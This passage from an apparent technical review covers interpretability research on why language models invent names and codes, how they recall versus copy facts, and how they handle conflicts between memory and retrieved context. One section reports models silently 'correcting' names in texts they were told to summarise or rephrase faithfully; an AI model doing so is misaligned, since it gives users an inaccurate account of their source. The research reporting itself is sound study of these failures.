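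### Familiar and unfamiliar names

To abstain at the right times, a model needs some internal signal of what it can recall. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found one in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

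Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity features was active on both the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", so it worked across different types of entity. The features that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers.

Ferrando and colleagues then changed the strength of these features while the model answered questions. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Turning up the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously refused to discuss. Removing the unknown-entity feature's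 direction from the model's weights reduced refusals much more. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

These features also affect how the model recalls facts. Attention heads, the components that move information from earlier positions in a text, normally collect facts about an entity from the position of its name. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model could otherwise recall facts about the entity.

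In 2025, Anthropic's researchers described a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's series of interpretability papers. The model continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", but when the researchers asked the assistant which sport he plays, it apologized and said it could find no record of him. In the assistant, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default for any question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group, and features for known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress it.

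Turning up the known-entity features made the model name a seemingly random sport for Batkin. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes led to uncertain answers such as "Hypothetical", but turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse that question. Most of the interventions also had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

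The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model refuse. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, the model said it couldn't confidently name one. The Karpathy error resembles giving a real identifier that belongs to something else.

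This misfire may be especially common with opaque codes. Tremor is a familiar concept, so a signal based on familiarity would favour answering even though the model has rarely seen tremor's code, HP:0001337. None of these experiments tested codes, so this is only a plausible explanation for why models seldom decline to give one.

Training a model to refuse doesn't easily fix errors about familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. The paper separates hallucinations that draw on real associations with the subject from those that don't. Models trained to refuse on examples of the second kind refused only 28% of the questions that had led to the first kind. Training on the first kind raised this to 33%.

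A model can have a clear internal signal of whether a name is familiar and still not use it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) asked Polish-language Bielik models and related ones about made-up athletes. The models wrote fluent biographies and almost never refused, although their activations separated known from unknown athletes almost perfectly. Given the same prompts, Google's Gemma-4-12B refused on all five attempts for 24 of 42 made-up athletes, 28 of 42 obscure real ones and 7 of 42 well-known ones.

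Gemma's refusals therefore didn't separate made-up athletes from obscure real ones, and neither did the signal in the Bielik study. A system that abstains whenever a name is unfamiliar would withhold correct answers about some real people. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns of this risk and reports that changing activations can suppress abstention as easily as cause it.

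### What "confident" can mean

People often call an invented name a confident mistake. By "confident" they may mean that the wording is fluent, that the model gave the name's tokens a high probability, or that the output includes a statement of certainty. One of these can be present without the others, and each relates differently to whether the name is right.

Fluent wording is a poor guide to whether a model knows a name. In tests of how well models recognise people's names, *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found that some models often refused when the name was little known, while others never refused and always wrote a confident-looking biography. When a model never refuses, a fluent biography is no evidence that it knows the person, and a well-formed code is no better evidence of knowledge.

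*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, to detect invented entities in long answers. Detection was scored by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen invented entity as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Entropy scored between 0.65 and 0.74 across two models and two sets of tests, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the correct entities, it caught only 24% to 30% of the invented ones.

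Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations scored above 0.85. More elaborate ones detected up to about 70% of invented entities at the same rate of false alarms. So the activations contain information about errors that entropy does not capture. Ferrando and colleagues also found a single feature, active on text about undisclosed or unknown information, that separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.73 in a small Gemma chat model.

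Token probability may be a better measure of a model's uncertainty for codes than for prose. A model can express the same fact in many ways and divide its probability among them, so a low probability for one wording doesn't mean the model is unsure of the fact. A code has only one correct spelling. If the probabilities in the phenotype example are well calibrated, multiplying them gives a 2.6% chance that the code is right, and a program could discard it. But post-training can make these probabilities less reliable, as it did with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

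A model's stated certainty can also be unreliable. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-entity feature made "yes" less likely for known entities, so the feature has some influence on the stated answer. *I-CALM* (2026) cites comparisons in which token probability and stated confidence sometimes agreed and sometimes differed. It also cites work showing that training on human ratings can make a model's language more overconfident.

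Telling a model to answer only if it knows the answer doesn't always stop it from inventing one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

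## How does the network recall a name, and how does it copy one?

Recall and copying often produce the same answer, which makes them hard to tell apart. Researchers therefore use prompts in which the two lead to different answers, such as this one:

```
The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is
```

The model continues with "Warsaw" if it recalls the capital and "London" if it copies from the context. This is a knowledge conflict, where the answer in the context differs from the one in the model's parametric knowledge. Experimenters have used many facts and wordings, but most prompts work like this one.

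### What a layer does

GPT-2, Llama and similar models are stacks of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer. For every token in the text, the model keeps a list of numbers, its state, and each layer adds to it:

new state = old state + output of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward layer

After the last layer, the model turns the state at the final token into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores, called logits, determine how likely each token is to come next.

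At position i, an attention head's output is a weighted sum of information from that position and earlier ones:

head output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W)

where xⱼ is the state at position j, aᵢⱼ is the share of its attention that the head gives to that position, and W is a matrix that determines what the head carries over. A feed-forward layer works on each position separately, and its output is also a weighted sum:

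feed-forward output = Σₖ f(x · keyₖ) valueₖ

In a feed-forward layer, each key is a pattern learned in training, and each value is what the layer adds to the state when that pattern is present. For example, the state at "Poland" might match a key whose value makes "Warsaw" more likely. This is why researchers think feed-forward layers hold much of a model's parametric knowledge.

The final state is a sum, so researchers can convert each component's output into logits and see whether it favours "Warsaw" or "London". This method, known as the logit lens, shows what a component contributes directly, but the model might give the same answer without that component. To find out whether the component affects the answer, researchers have to remove its output, scale it or replace it with the output from another prompt, and check whether the answer changes.

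### Recalling "Warsaw"

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes recall as a process with two main stages. First, early feed-forward layers add related information to the state at the subject, "Poland". This might include the country's language, continent and capital. Attention heads in later layers then extract the requested attribute and move it to the final "is", where it raises the logit of "Warsaw". These heads often hold some of the knowledge themselves, in weights that map subjects to attributes. Part of the evidence comes from causal experiments in which Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions.

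It is less certain that the fact is stored at the subject. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, applied the logit lens to GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) and found that in the early layers, the correct answer had its highest logits at the subject. But Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that many of the test prompts asked for the maker of a product such as "Microsoft Office 2007", whose name contains the answer. For prompts about arts and entertainment, which seldom reveal the answer, the correct answer did not have high logits at the subject. The logit lens is unreliable in early layers, so low logits there don't prove that the information is absent.

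Recall also combines several mechanisms. *Summing Up the Facts* studied prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found four independent mechanisms whose contributions add up. Each may be too weak to produce the answer alone. In the Poland example, one mechanism might make capital cities more likely and another might do the same for places in Poland, so "Warsaw" would get support from both. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, traced recall in models from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B and found the same mechanisms whether or not the prompt included worked examples.

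These studies traced ordinary facts, so it is unclear how well their accounts apply to codes. GPT-4 often gave the Gene Ontology code of a similarly named term, which a sum of partial contributions could help explain. If several mechanisms make codes from the right area more likely, but none makes the right digits much more likely, the model could produce a neighbouring code.

### Copying "London"

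The simplest copying circuit uses two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the state at "London" includes a record of "is". At the final "is", the second head, called an induction head, attends to the earlier position whose record matches the current token and raises the logit of the token there, "London". This circuit doesn't use any knowledge of Poland or of capitals, so it would work equally well on made-up words.

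Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that besides the heads described above, which copy one token at a time, models have "concept induction heads". These attend to the last token of a word or name and copy its meaning as a unit.

To find both kinds of head, they took each head's output from a prompt that contained something to copy and inserted it into a prompt that did not. A head counted as a token copier if this raised the probability of the next token in a random string. To find concept copiers, they inserted the output just before a multi-token name began and measured the effect on the name's second token. A head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written the "w" of "waxwing" is probably copying the whole word. Few heads ranked high on both tests. Some heads also raised the probability of later tokens in random strings,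 but the largest of these effects were at most a third as large as those for names.

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the top heads of each kind by replacing their outputs with average values. In Llama-2-7B, disabling the token copiers ruined the copying of random tokens but left translation intact. Disabling the concept copiers damaged the model's ability to translate and to produce synonyms and antonyms, but not its ability to copy random tokens. In both cases, the model could still copy ordinary English words. Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved similarly, and the results for Pythia-6.9B were less clear.

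With 32 token copiers disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to repeat, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B wrote different code with the same purpose when it was supposed to copy a short Python loop.

### Why codes are harder to copy than words

The digits of an opaque code such as HP:0001337 have no meaning for a concept copier to carry, so the code is more like the random strings, which depend on token copiers. Copying by meaning can also fail for a lexicalized identifier such as TP53, because the model might write "p53", a common name for the protein, instead of the official gene symbol.

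Every token also has to be right. If a model copies each token correctly 99% of the time, it gets a five-token code right about 95% of the time (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). If a program needs four such codes in one query, the model would get all four right about 82% of the time.

Copying a code from a list is also harder when several codes start with the same characters. Suppose the context gives HP:0001337 for tremor and HP:0001251 for ataxia, and the model is writing the code for tremor and has reached "HP:000". A head that matches only the previous token finds two continuations, "133" and "125" if the tokenizer splits the digits that way. The model must also use the word "tremor" to choose between them. Feucht and colleagues didn't test real codes, and in their copying tasks they scored only the first token of each item, so their results don't show how often a model copies a whole code correctly.

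### Heads that favour memory or context

In the Poland prompt, recall and copying both contribute to the logits at the final "is". Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual heads that determine the outcome. They gave models the false sentence and then asked "What is the capital of Poland?" instead of repeating the sentence. Pairing 248 countries and territories with many wrong capitals produced almost 63,000 prompts.

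They used the logit lens on each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B to compare the head's contributions to "Warsaw" and "London". A few heads consistently favoured the memorized city, and others favoured the city in the context. They chose one head of each kind, called them the memory head and the in-context head, and multiplied each head's output by a factor tuned on 200 examples.

Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that gave the context's city from 26% to 86% and lowered the share that gave the memorized city from 43% to 4%, so this one head can control the answer. But a negative factor reverses the head's output instead of just removing it, so the result doesn't show that recall normally depends mostly on this head.

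The other interventions had smaller effects. Strengthening the in-context head increased the share of answers taken from the context by only 12 percentage points, and strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized answers to only about 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that attention heads alone may not be enough to restore a memory, because feed-forward layers also store facts.

The memory head also seems to be specific to geography. The tokens it promotes most strongly are largely geographical, and scaling it didn't have the same effect on prompts from CounterFact, a collection of facts about many subjects. On those prompts, memorized and copied answers both became less common, and invalid answers became more common.

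Ortu and colleagues took 10,000 prompts from CounterFact for each of two models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, keeping only facts whose answer is a single token. They put "Redefine:" before the false sentence and repeated the sentence up to the missing word, as in the Poland prompt. GPT-2 small gave the correct answer on 4% of these prompts and Pythia-6.9B on 30%.

In GPT-2 small, two heads accounted for about 70% of the contributions from heads that favoured the correct answer. They attended mostly to the false answer, "London", and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "Poland" and promoting "Warsaw". Removing both heads cut correct answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying each head's attention to "London" by five raised correct answers to about 50%. Changing three attention values in Pythia-6.9B had a similar result.

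These heads therefore helped the correct answer mainly by suppressing its competitor. Suppressing "London" makes "Warsaw" the top prediction if recall has already given "Warsaw" the next-highest logit, but it can't supply a fact that the model hasn't learned.

### Suppressing true statements

Ortu and colleagues described these heads as strengthening factual recall. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments on the same two models and reproduced most of the results, but disagreed with this interpretation. The heads might suppress statements the model treats as false, or might suppress copying in general.

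To distinguish the two, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false answers in the prompts with true ones, so the Poland prompt would begin "The capital of Poland is Warsaw". If the heads suppress only falsehoods, strengthening them should not reduce the share of correct answers. But GPT-2 small's share fell below 90% when they multiplied the attention values by five, and below 70% when they multiplied them by ten. Pythia-6.9B's share also fell below 70% at a factor of ten, and most of its other answers were "the" or "also".

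This is causal evidence that the heads suppress copying whether or not the statement is true. Strengthening the heads would therefore make a model less likely to use a code from a trusted database.

Some of the apparent recall was also copying. In 62% of GPT-2 small's prompts, the subject contained the correct answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". At a factor of ten, the model got 71% of these prompts right but only 23% of the others, where it gave neither the true nor the false answer 45% of the time. Pythia-6.9B depended less on such hints. Strengthening its heads raised correct answers from about 30% to 40% on prompts without a hint.

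The heads' effects also varied with the subject of the question. One head in Pythia-6.9B favoured the context's answer when the question was about a location, but the memorized answer when it was about a language. Its average contribution was near zero, so a search for heads with a large average effect would have missed it. This evidence comes from the logit lens, so it shows what the head contributed to each answer but not how much the model depended on the head.

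Dotsinski and colleagues also found problems with the test data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model knew, but GPT-2 small's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 facts, and Pythia-6.9B's was correct for 9,137. After filtering the prompts again, Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the main findings on both models.

They had less success with Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model they tested. It had only one head that strongly favoured the copied answer. Disabling that head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the correct answer, raised correct answers only from 15% to 22%. The work may be spread across many heads in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones.

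The wording of the prompt strongly affected small models' answers. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, GPT-2 small's correct answers rose from 5% to 50% without any change to its heads. A repeated sentence gives an induction head an exact match to continue, which makes copying especially likely. These experiments are therefore better evidence of how copying works than of how often a model in everyday use follows its context.

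### When a head changes sides

The labels "memory head" and "context head" imply that a head always favours the same source. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this with two kinds of prompt, each containing a false capital. One was almost identical to the Poland example. The other put the false answer in a coherent paragraph of supporting evidence, which makes a model much more likely to give that answer.

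They removed heads from Gemma one at a time and measured the probability of each answer. Removing one head raised the probability of the answer given in the context by 0.13 with the short prompt and lowered it by 0.17 with the paragraph. Of the four heads whose removal most increased this probability with the short prompt, two had the opposite effect when removed with the paragraph. A head's effect therefore depends on the information it receives from earlier layers.

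For the same reason, useful interventions can interfere with one another. With the paragraph prompt, the memorized answer initially had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised it to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. But removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14, perhaps because changing earlier heads altered the input to later ones.

Li, Chen and Tong designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid both problems. It first uses four examples to select about five heads that push the answer in the desired direction in every type of conflict. It then runs the model once without changes and saves those heads' outputs. On a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs, so an intervention in an early layer can't distort the signals used in later ones.

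The method can push a model towards its memory or towards its context. Li, Chen and Tong tested it on 11 datasets and six base models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters. They report that it beat the other methods in most cases. It could almost completely reverse a model's preference for the context, even when the supporting paragraph was present.

This is causal evidence that heads can control which source a model uses. But JuICE doesn't determine which source is right, so someone has to choose in advance whether to favour the context or the model's memory. A system that looks up codes would normally favour the context, though that would also make the model more likely to copy a wrong code if the search returned one.

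### Errors despite a correct document

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied cases in RAG where the retrieved documents are accurate and relevant but the answer still contradicts or goes beyond them. If the first sentence of the Poland prompt came from a document the user trusted, "London" would be the right answer and "Warsaw" would count as a hallucination.

They first computed two scores for responses from Llama-2-7B-chat. The external context score estimates how closely the model's output follows the parts of the document that a head attends to. For each response token, they averaged the final-layer states of the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention from the head. The score is the similarity between this average and the response token's state.

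The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction. Sun and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate the next-token probabilities just before and just after the layer, then calculated the difference between the two distributions. They reasoned that a large change means the layer has added a lot of stored knowledge.

They applied the scores to RAGTruth, a collection of summaries and other responses in which people marked hallucinations. For 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, the context score was higher on average in truthful responses. The heads whose scores were most closely related to hallucination also tended to be copying heads, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.46 on two measures. In the later layers, the parametric knowledge score was higher in hallucinated responses.

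These results are correlational, and neither score measures exactly what its name suggests. For example, a feed-forward layer can change a prediction by processing information from the document, which would also raise the parametric score. When the model could answer a question without the document, its truthful answers had lower parametric scores than its hallucinations. A high parametric score may therefore mean that late layers are changing the prediction a lot, whether or not they are adding a real memory.

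Sun and colleagues also found that when the model hallucinated, the heads had attended to the right part of the document in 77.5% of cases, as judged by GPT-4o. So the model often seems to find the relevant passage but lose the information before it writes the answer. Sun and colleagues suggest that heads that suppress copying may be responsible, but they didn't test this.

To look for causes, they replaced the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise and, separately, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes reduced the probability of truthful responses much more than similar changes to nearby components did, so truthful responses depend on these components. But the changes were drastic, so the results don't establish that ordinary variation in these components causes most hallucinations.

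ReDeEP, the detector that Sun and colleagues built from these scores, adds up the parametric scores of selected feed-forward layers and subtracts the context scores of selected copying heads:

hallucination score = α × parametric scores − β × context scores

The weights α and β come from fitting the formula to examples. The version that works on passages instead of single tokens beat every other method they tried on RAGTruth and on Dolly (AC), a second set of tasks with accurate documents. The table gives the AUC, for which random guessing scores 0.5:

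| Model | RAGTruth: ReDeEP | RAGTruth: best other method | Dolly (AC): ReDeEP | Dolly (AC): best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

The advantage on RAGTruth is small, and all three models are old. The responses were whole passages, which makes the test more realistic than one with single-token answers, but it doesn't show how well the detector would catch one wrong digit in a code.

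Sun and colleagues also used the score to correct the model as it writes. When a token's score passes a threshold, their method, AARF, strengthens the copying heads and weakens the selected feed-forward layers. GPT-4o compared the new responses with the originals and judged the new ones more truthful overall. This supports the idea that changing the balance between the components can help. Because AARF changes both at once, the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

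### Facts supplied as triples

Many systems put triples from a knowledge base into the prompt as short lines of text. In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors with such lists show similar signs. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat 5,000 questions about films, each with 20 triples such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The list always included the triples needed for the answer.

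They measured how much of the model's attention went to the triples that link the question to the answer, and how similar the model's state at each answer token was to the supporting triples. They then divided the answers into high and low groups on each measure. They did the same with film questions that require two steps and with questions about tables. These are the shares of wrong answers:

| Attention to the linking triples | Similarity to the supporting triples | One-step questions | Two-step questions | Tables |
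|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |

At each level of attention, answers with higher similarity were wrong less often, by about 1 to 18 percentage points. Attention was not consistently related to errors. Among answers with low similarity, those with concentrated attention had half as many errors on one-step questions but three times as many on two-step questions.

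Li, Han and colleagues conclude that hallucination is consistently associated with feed-forward layers failing to use the supplied facts. However, their measurements don't isolate those layers, because they come from a state near the end of the network that also includes the outputs of attention heads. The study is also observational, as the researchers acknowledge, and covers models of up to 7 billion parameters. On one-step questions, the correlation between similarity and correct answers was only 0.15.

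A detector trained on the two measures did much better than we might expect from those correlations. Its AUC was 0.83 for Llama-2-7B and 0.85 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.69 and 0.50 for the best other methods. But both measures start from the triples that connect the question to the correct answer. A system without that answer can't identify those triples in the same way, so it would need a substitute for them before it could use the detector.

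## When the context supplies a name, does the model use it?

Looking up a name and placing it in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. In 2021, researchers found that models often ignored a passage and answered from memory. Later models seldom give the answer they remember when a single coherent passage contradicts it, even if the passage is false. They are less reliable when the passage also mentions the name they remember, when they have already given a different answer, and when the documents don't contain the answer.

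### Swapping the answer in a passage

Longpre and colleagues created knowledge conflicts by entity substitution. They took questions paired with a passage containing the answer, and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name of the same type. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in April 1917, for example, they changed "Germany" to "Taiwan". When asked who the US fought in the First World War, a model that relies on the passage should answer "Taiwan", while one that relies on memory will still answer "Germany".

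They counted only the questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and summarized the results in a memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

Here p(original) is the share of altered passages for which the model gives the original name, and p(substitute) is the share for which it gives the new one. If a model gives the original name 20% of the time, the substitute 50% of the time and something else 30% of the time, its ratio is 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. The ratio excludes those other answers, so a low ratio doesn't prove that a model reliably uses the name in the passage. A model that gave the substitute 10% of the time and never gave the original would score zero.

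In these tests, Longpre and colleagues mainly used T5, a Google model they fine-tuned to answer questions from retrieved passages. When they trained it on Natural Questions, a standard set of general questions, it rarely gave the substitute name more than half the time and gave the original name up to 20% of the time. When they trained it on questions about news articles, it gave the original name up to 75% of the time.

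Larger models relied more on memory. For questions whose answers had appeared in fine-tuning, the ratio rose from under 15% for the smallest T5 (60 million parameters) to at least 50% for the largest (11 billion). Longpre and colleagues also trained some versions on passages that the search system had ranked lower, which contained the answer less often. These versions ignored the altered passages more, presumably because they had learned that passages often don't help. Training only on passages known to contain the answer kept the ratio very low.

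Such passages are expensive to collect, so Longpre and colleagues tried adding altered passages to the training data, with the substitute as the correct answer. The additions amounted to about a quarter of the original training set. The table shows the memorization ratio on altered passages and the share of exactly right answers on unaltered ones:

| Test questions | Ratio before | Ratio after | Right answers before | Right answers after |
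|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in fine-tuning | 29.5% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 64.9% |
| New, with answers seen in fine-tuning | 27.1% | 1.9% | 62.7% | 64.2% |
| New, with unseen answers | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.9% | 40.0% |
| News questions | 9.3% | 0.6% | 21.4% | 25.8% |

The model got worse on the questions it had trained on, where memory had helped, and better on all the others. The first column also shows that much of the problem came from fine-tuning. Before the remedy, the model seldom fell back on an answer it hadn't seen during fine-tuning.

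### What makes a passage persuasive

When only one name in a passage is swapped, the rest may still point to the original answer. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which London replaces Washington D.C. as the American capital, but the sentence still places the Washington Monument there. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The model may have read the new name but treated it as a mistake.

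To remove such clues, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write false passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight models a question without documents and recorded its answer and the background information it gave in support. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting it. One passage gave Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of the Kingdom of France. It placed the royal palace there and cited the French government's website. A separate model checked that each passage supported its answer.

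They also dropped questions on which a model changed its answer when given its own background text, since its confidence in the first answer was evidently low. GPT-4 changed 4% of its answers to PopQA, a set of questions about Wikidata entities, and the open model Vicuna-33B changed 17%.

Models that had kept their original answers despite the word swaps usually switched to the answers in the newly written passages, about 96% of the time according to a later summary in Jeripity Venkata (2026), *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. But when the prompt also contained a passage supporting the original answer, the models tended to keep that answer, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. This could matter for chatbots that search the web, because a search often returns pages that disagree.

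The written passages are more coherent than the word swaps, assert the false answer directly, and often offer evidence for it. The comparison therefore shows that such passages lead models to give the false answer, but not which feature is responsible.

Substitution tests can mislead in other ways. When Longpre and colleagues asked readers to find the answers in a sample of passages, the readers found the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages and 91% of the originals, so some test items were unclear. How a model should respond to an absurd passage is also debatable. When a name or place replaced a date or number, T5 kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions, and a sensible reader might do the same. But a system that draws on a trusted database needs a model that accepts surprising names, and resistance to absurd passages is a poor measure of how well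 a model would use a surprising name.

### Real documents

These tests set a false passage against a memory that was often correct, whereas people use RAG mainly to correct or extend what a model remembers. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested this more realistic case in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*. They kept only the questions that a model got wrong without documents, then gave it a real document containing the right answer. For example, a model might answer from memory that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873, then receive a biography with the correct answer, cholera.

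They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B on six collections of questions. The models repeated their wrong answer in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases. On average, Llama-2-7B gave the right answer 77% of the time, its old answer 1.6% of the time and a different wrong answer 21% of the time. Mixtral's averages were almost the same. Even when a document contradicted the models' memories, they misread it much more often than they repeated the remembered answer.

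The model repeated its remembered answer more often when the document also mentioned that answer. For example, one question asked for the main performer at the Super Bowl 50 halftime show. The model's remembered answer was Beyoncé, but the document listed Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. When Llama-2-7B repeated its remembered answer, that answer appeared in 32% to 88% of the documents, depending on the collection, compared with 5% to 28% of all documents.

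Kortukov and colleagues tested whether the mention itself was responsible by adding the model's remembered answer below the document, under the label "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B then gave the remembered answer 12.5% of the time instead of 1.4%. On SQuAD, another collection, its share of correct answers fell from 90% to 77%. A wrong name in the context therefore makes the mistake more likely, even when it is labeled as irrelevant.

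They also tried the opposite, blanking out the first token of the remembered answer wherever it appeared in the document. The models gave the remembered answer slightly less often, but they generally weren't correct more often. They mostly gave a different wrong answer, which suggests that they had not understood the passage.

These experiments didn't include codes, but the effect could matter for lookup. A search for "Michael Jackson" may return the singer's Wikidata number along with those of several namesakes. If a model wrongly associates a namesake's number with the singer, having that number in the list might make the model more likely to choose it.

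A model that follows the context may also give no sign that it would otherwise have answered differently. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a passage conflicted with what it had learned in training. It identified only 14% of the conflicts, or 64% when asked to reason first. When they asked for both the passage's answer and the model's own, it gave both correctly 3% of the time, and more detailed instructions raised this to 57%. Newer models may do better.

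### Correcting the source

A model can also replace a wrong name in its source with the right one. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, call this harmful factuality hallucination. For example, a teacher might ask for a summary of a student's essay that describes Confucius as an American philosopher. A summary that calls him Chinese is true but hides the student's mistake. This would also be a problem in summaries of legal or medical records, where the error itself may be important.

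Li and colleagues altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked eight models to summarize or rephrase the texts. They either added random noise to a name's embedding and substituted the vocabulary word nearest to the result, or had GPT-4o pick a different name of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They counted an output as a correction if it contained the original name but not the new one.

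Corrections look rare in the summaries, but this is largely because the summaries left out most of the altered names altogether. GPT-4o, for example, mentioned neither version 83% of the time in the random-noise test. The table therefore also gives the memorization ratio, calculated from the published results. It is the share of corrections among outputs that contain exactly one of the two names:

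| Model | Corrected, random noise | Ratio, random noise | Corrected, GPT-4o's names | Ratio, GPT-4o's names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.7% | 43% | 3.5% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 36% | 2.5% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 33% | 2.1% | 10% |
| o1 | 3.9% | 26% | 1.9% | 11% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 20% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.8% | 21% | 1.9% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

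When GPT-4o included a name that the noise had altered, it restored the original about a third of the time. Replacement names chosen by GPT-4o led to far fewer corrections. One likely reason is that they fit the text better, whereas the noise method can replace a name of several words with a single odd word. That would match the finding that models are less likely to follow incoherent passages.

Li and colleagues conclude that corrections increase with model size. Comparisons within the Llama family and between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini support this, but o4-mini made more corrections than o1, so size can't be the only factor. They also found that GPT-4o corrected names more often in the first quarter of a text than in the last quarter (11.8% versus 1.0% in the random-noise test). Most of that gap exists because summaries mention more names from the beginning. Among outputs that contained one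 version of the name, the rates were 43% and 21%.

GPT-4o also corrected names when rephrasing, although it had been told to preserve the meaning. It corrected 10.5% of the names altered by noise and 2.3% of the names it had chosen itself. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the text, not internal knowledge, roughly halved the corrections in their summaries.

A model could do the same to a code. If a registry replaces an identifier after the model's training ends, the model might change the new code back to the old one, which would be both unfaithful to the source and wrong. Li and colleagues tested names in ordinary text, so how often this happens with codes is unknown.

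### One false sentence in three situations

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies disagree about whether models follow the context partly because the studies test three different situations, or "regimes". In the first, the model sees one document and answers. In the second, its own answer is also present and competes with the document. In the third, the instructions determine which source it should use.

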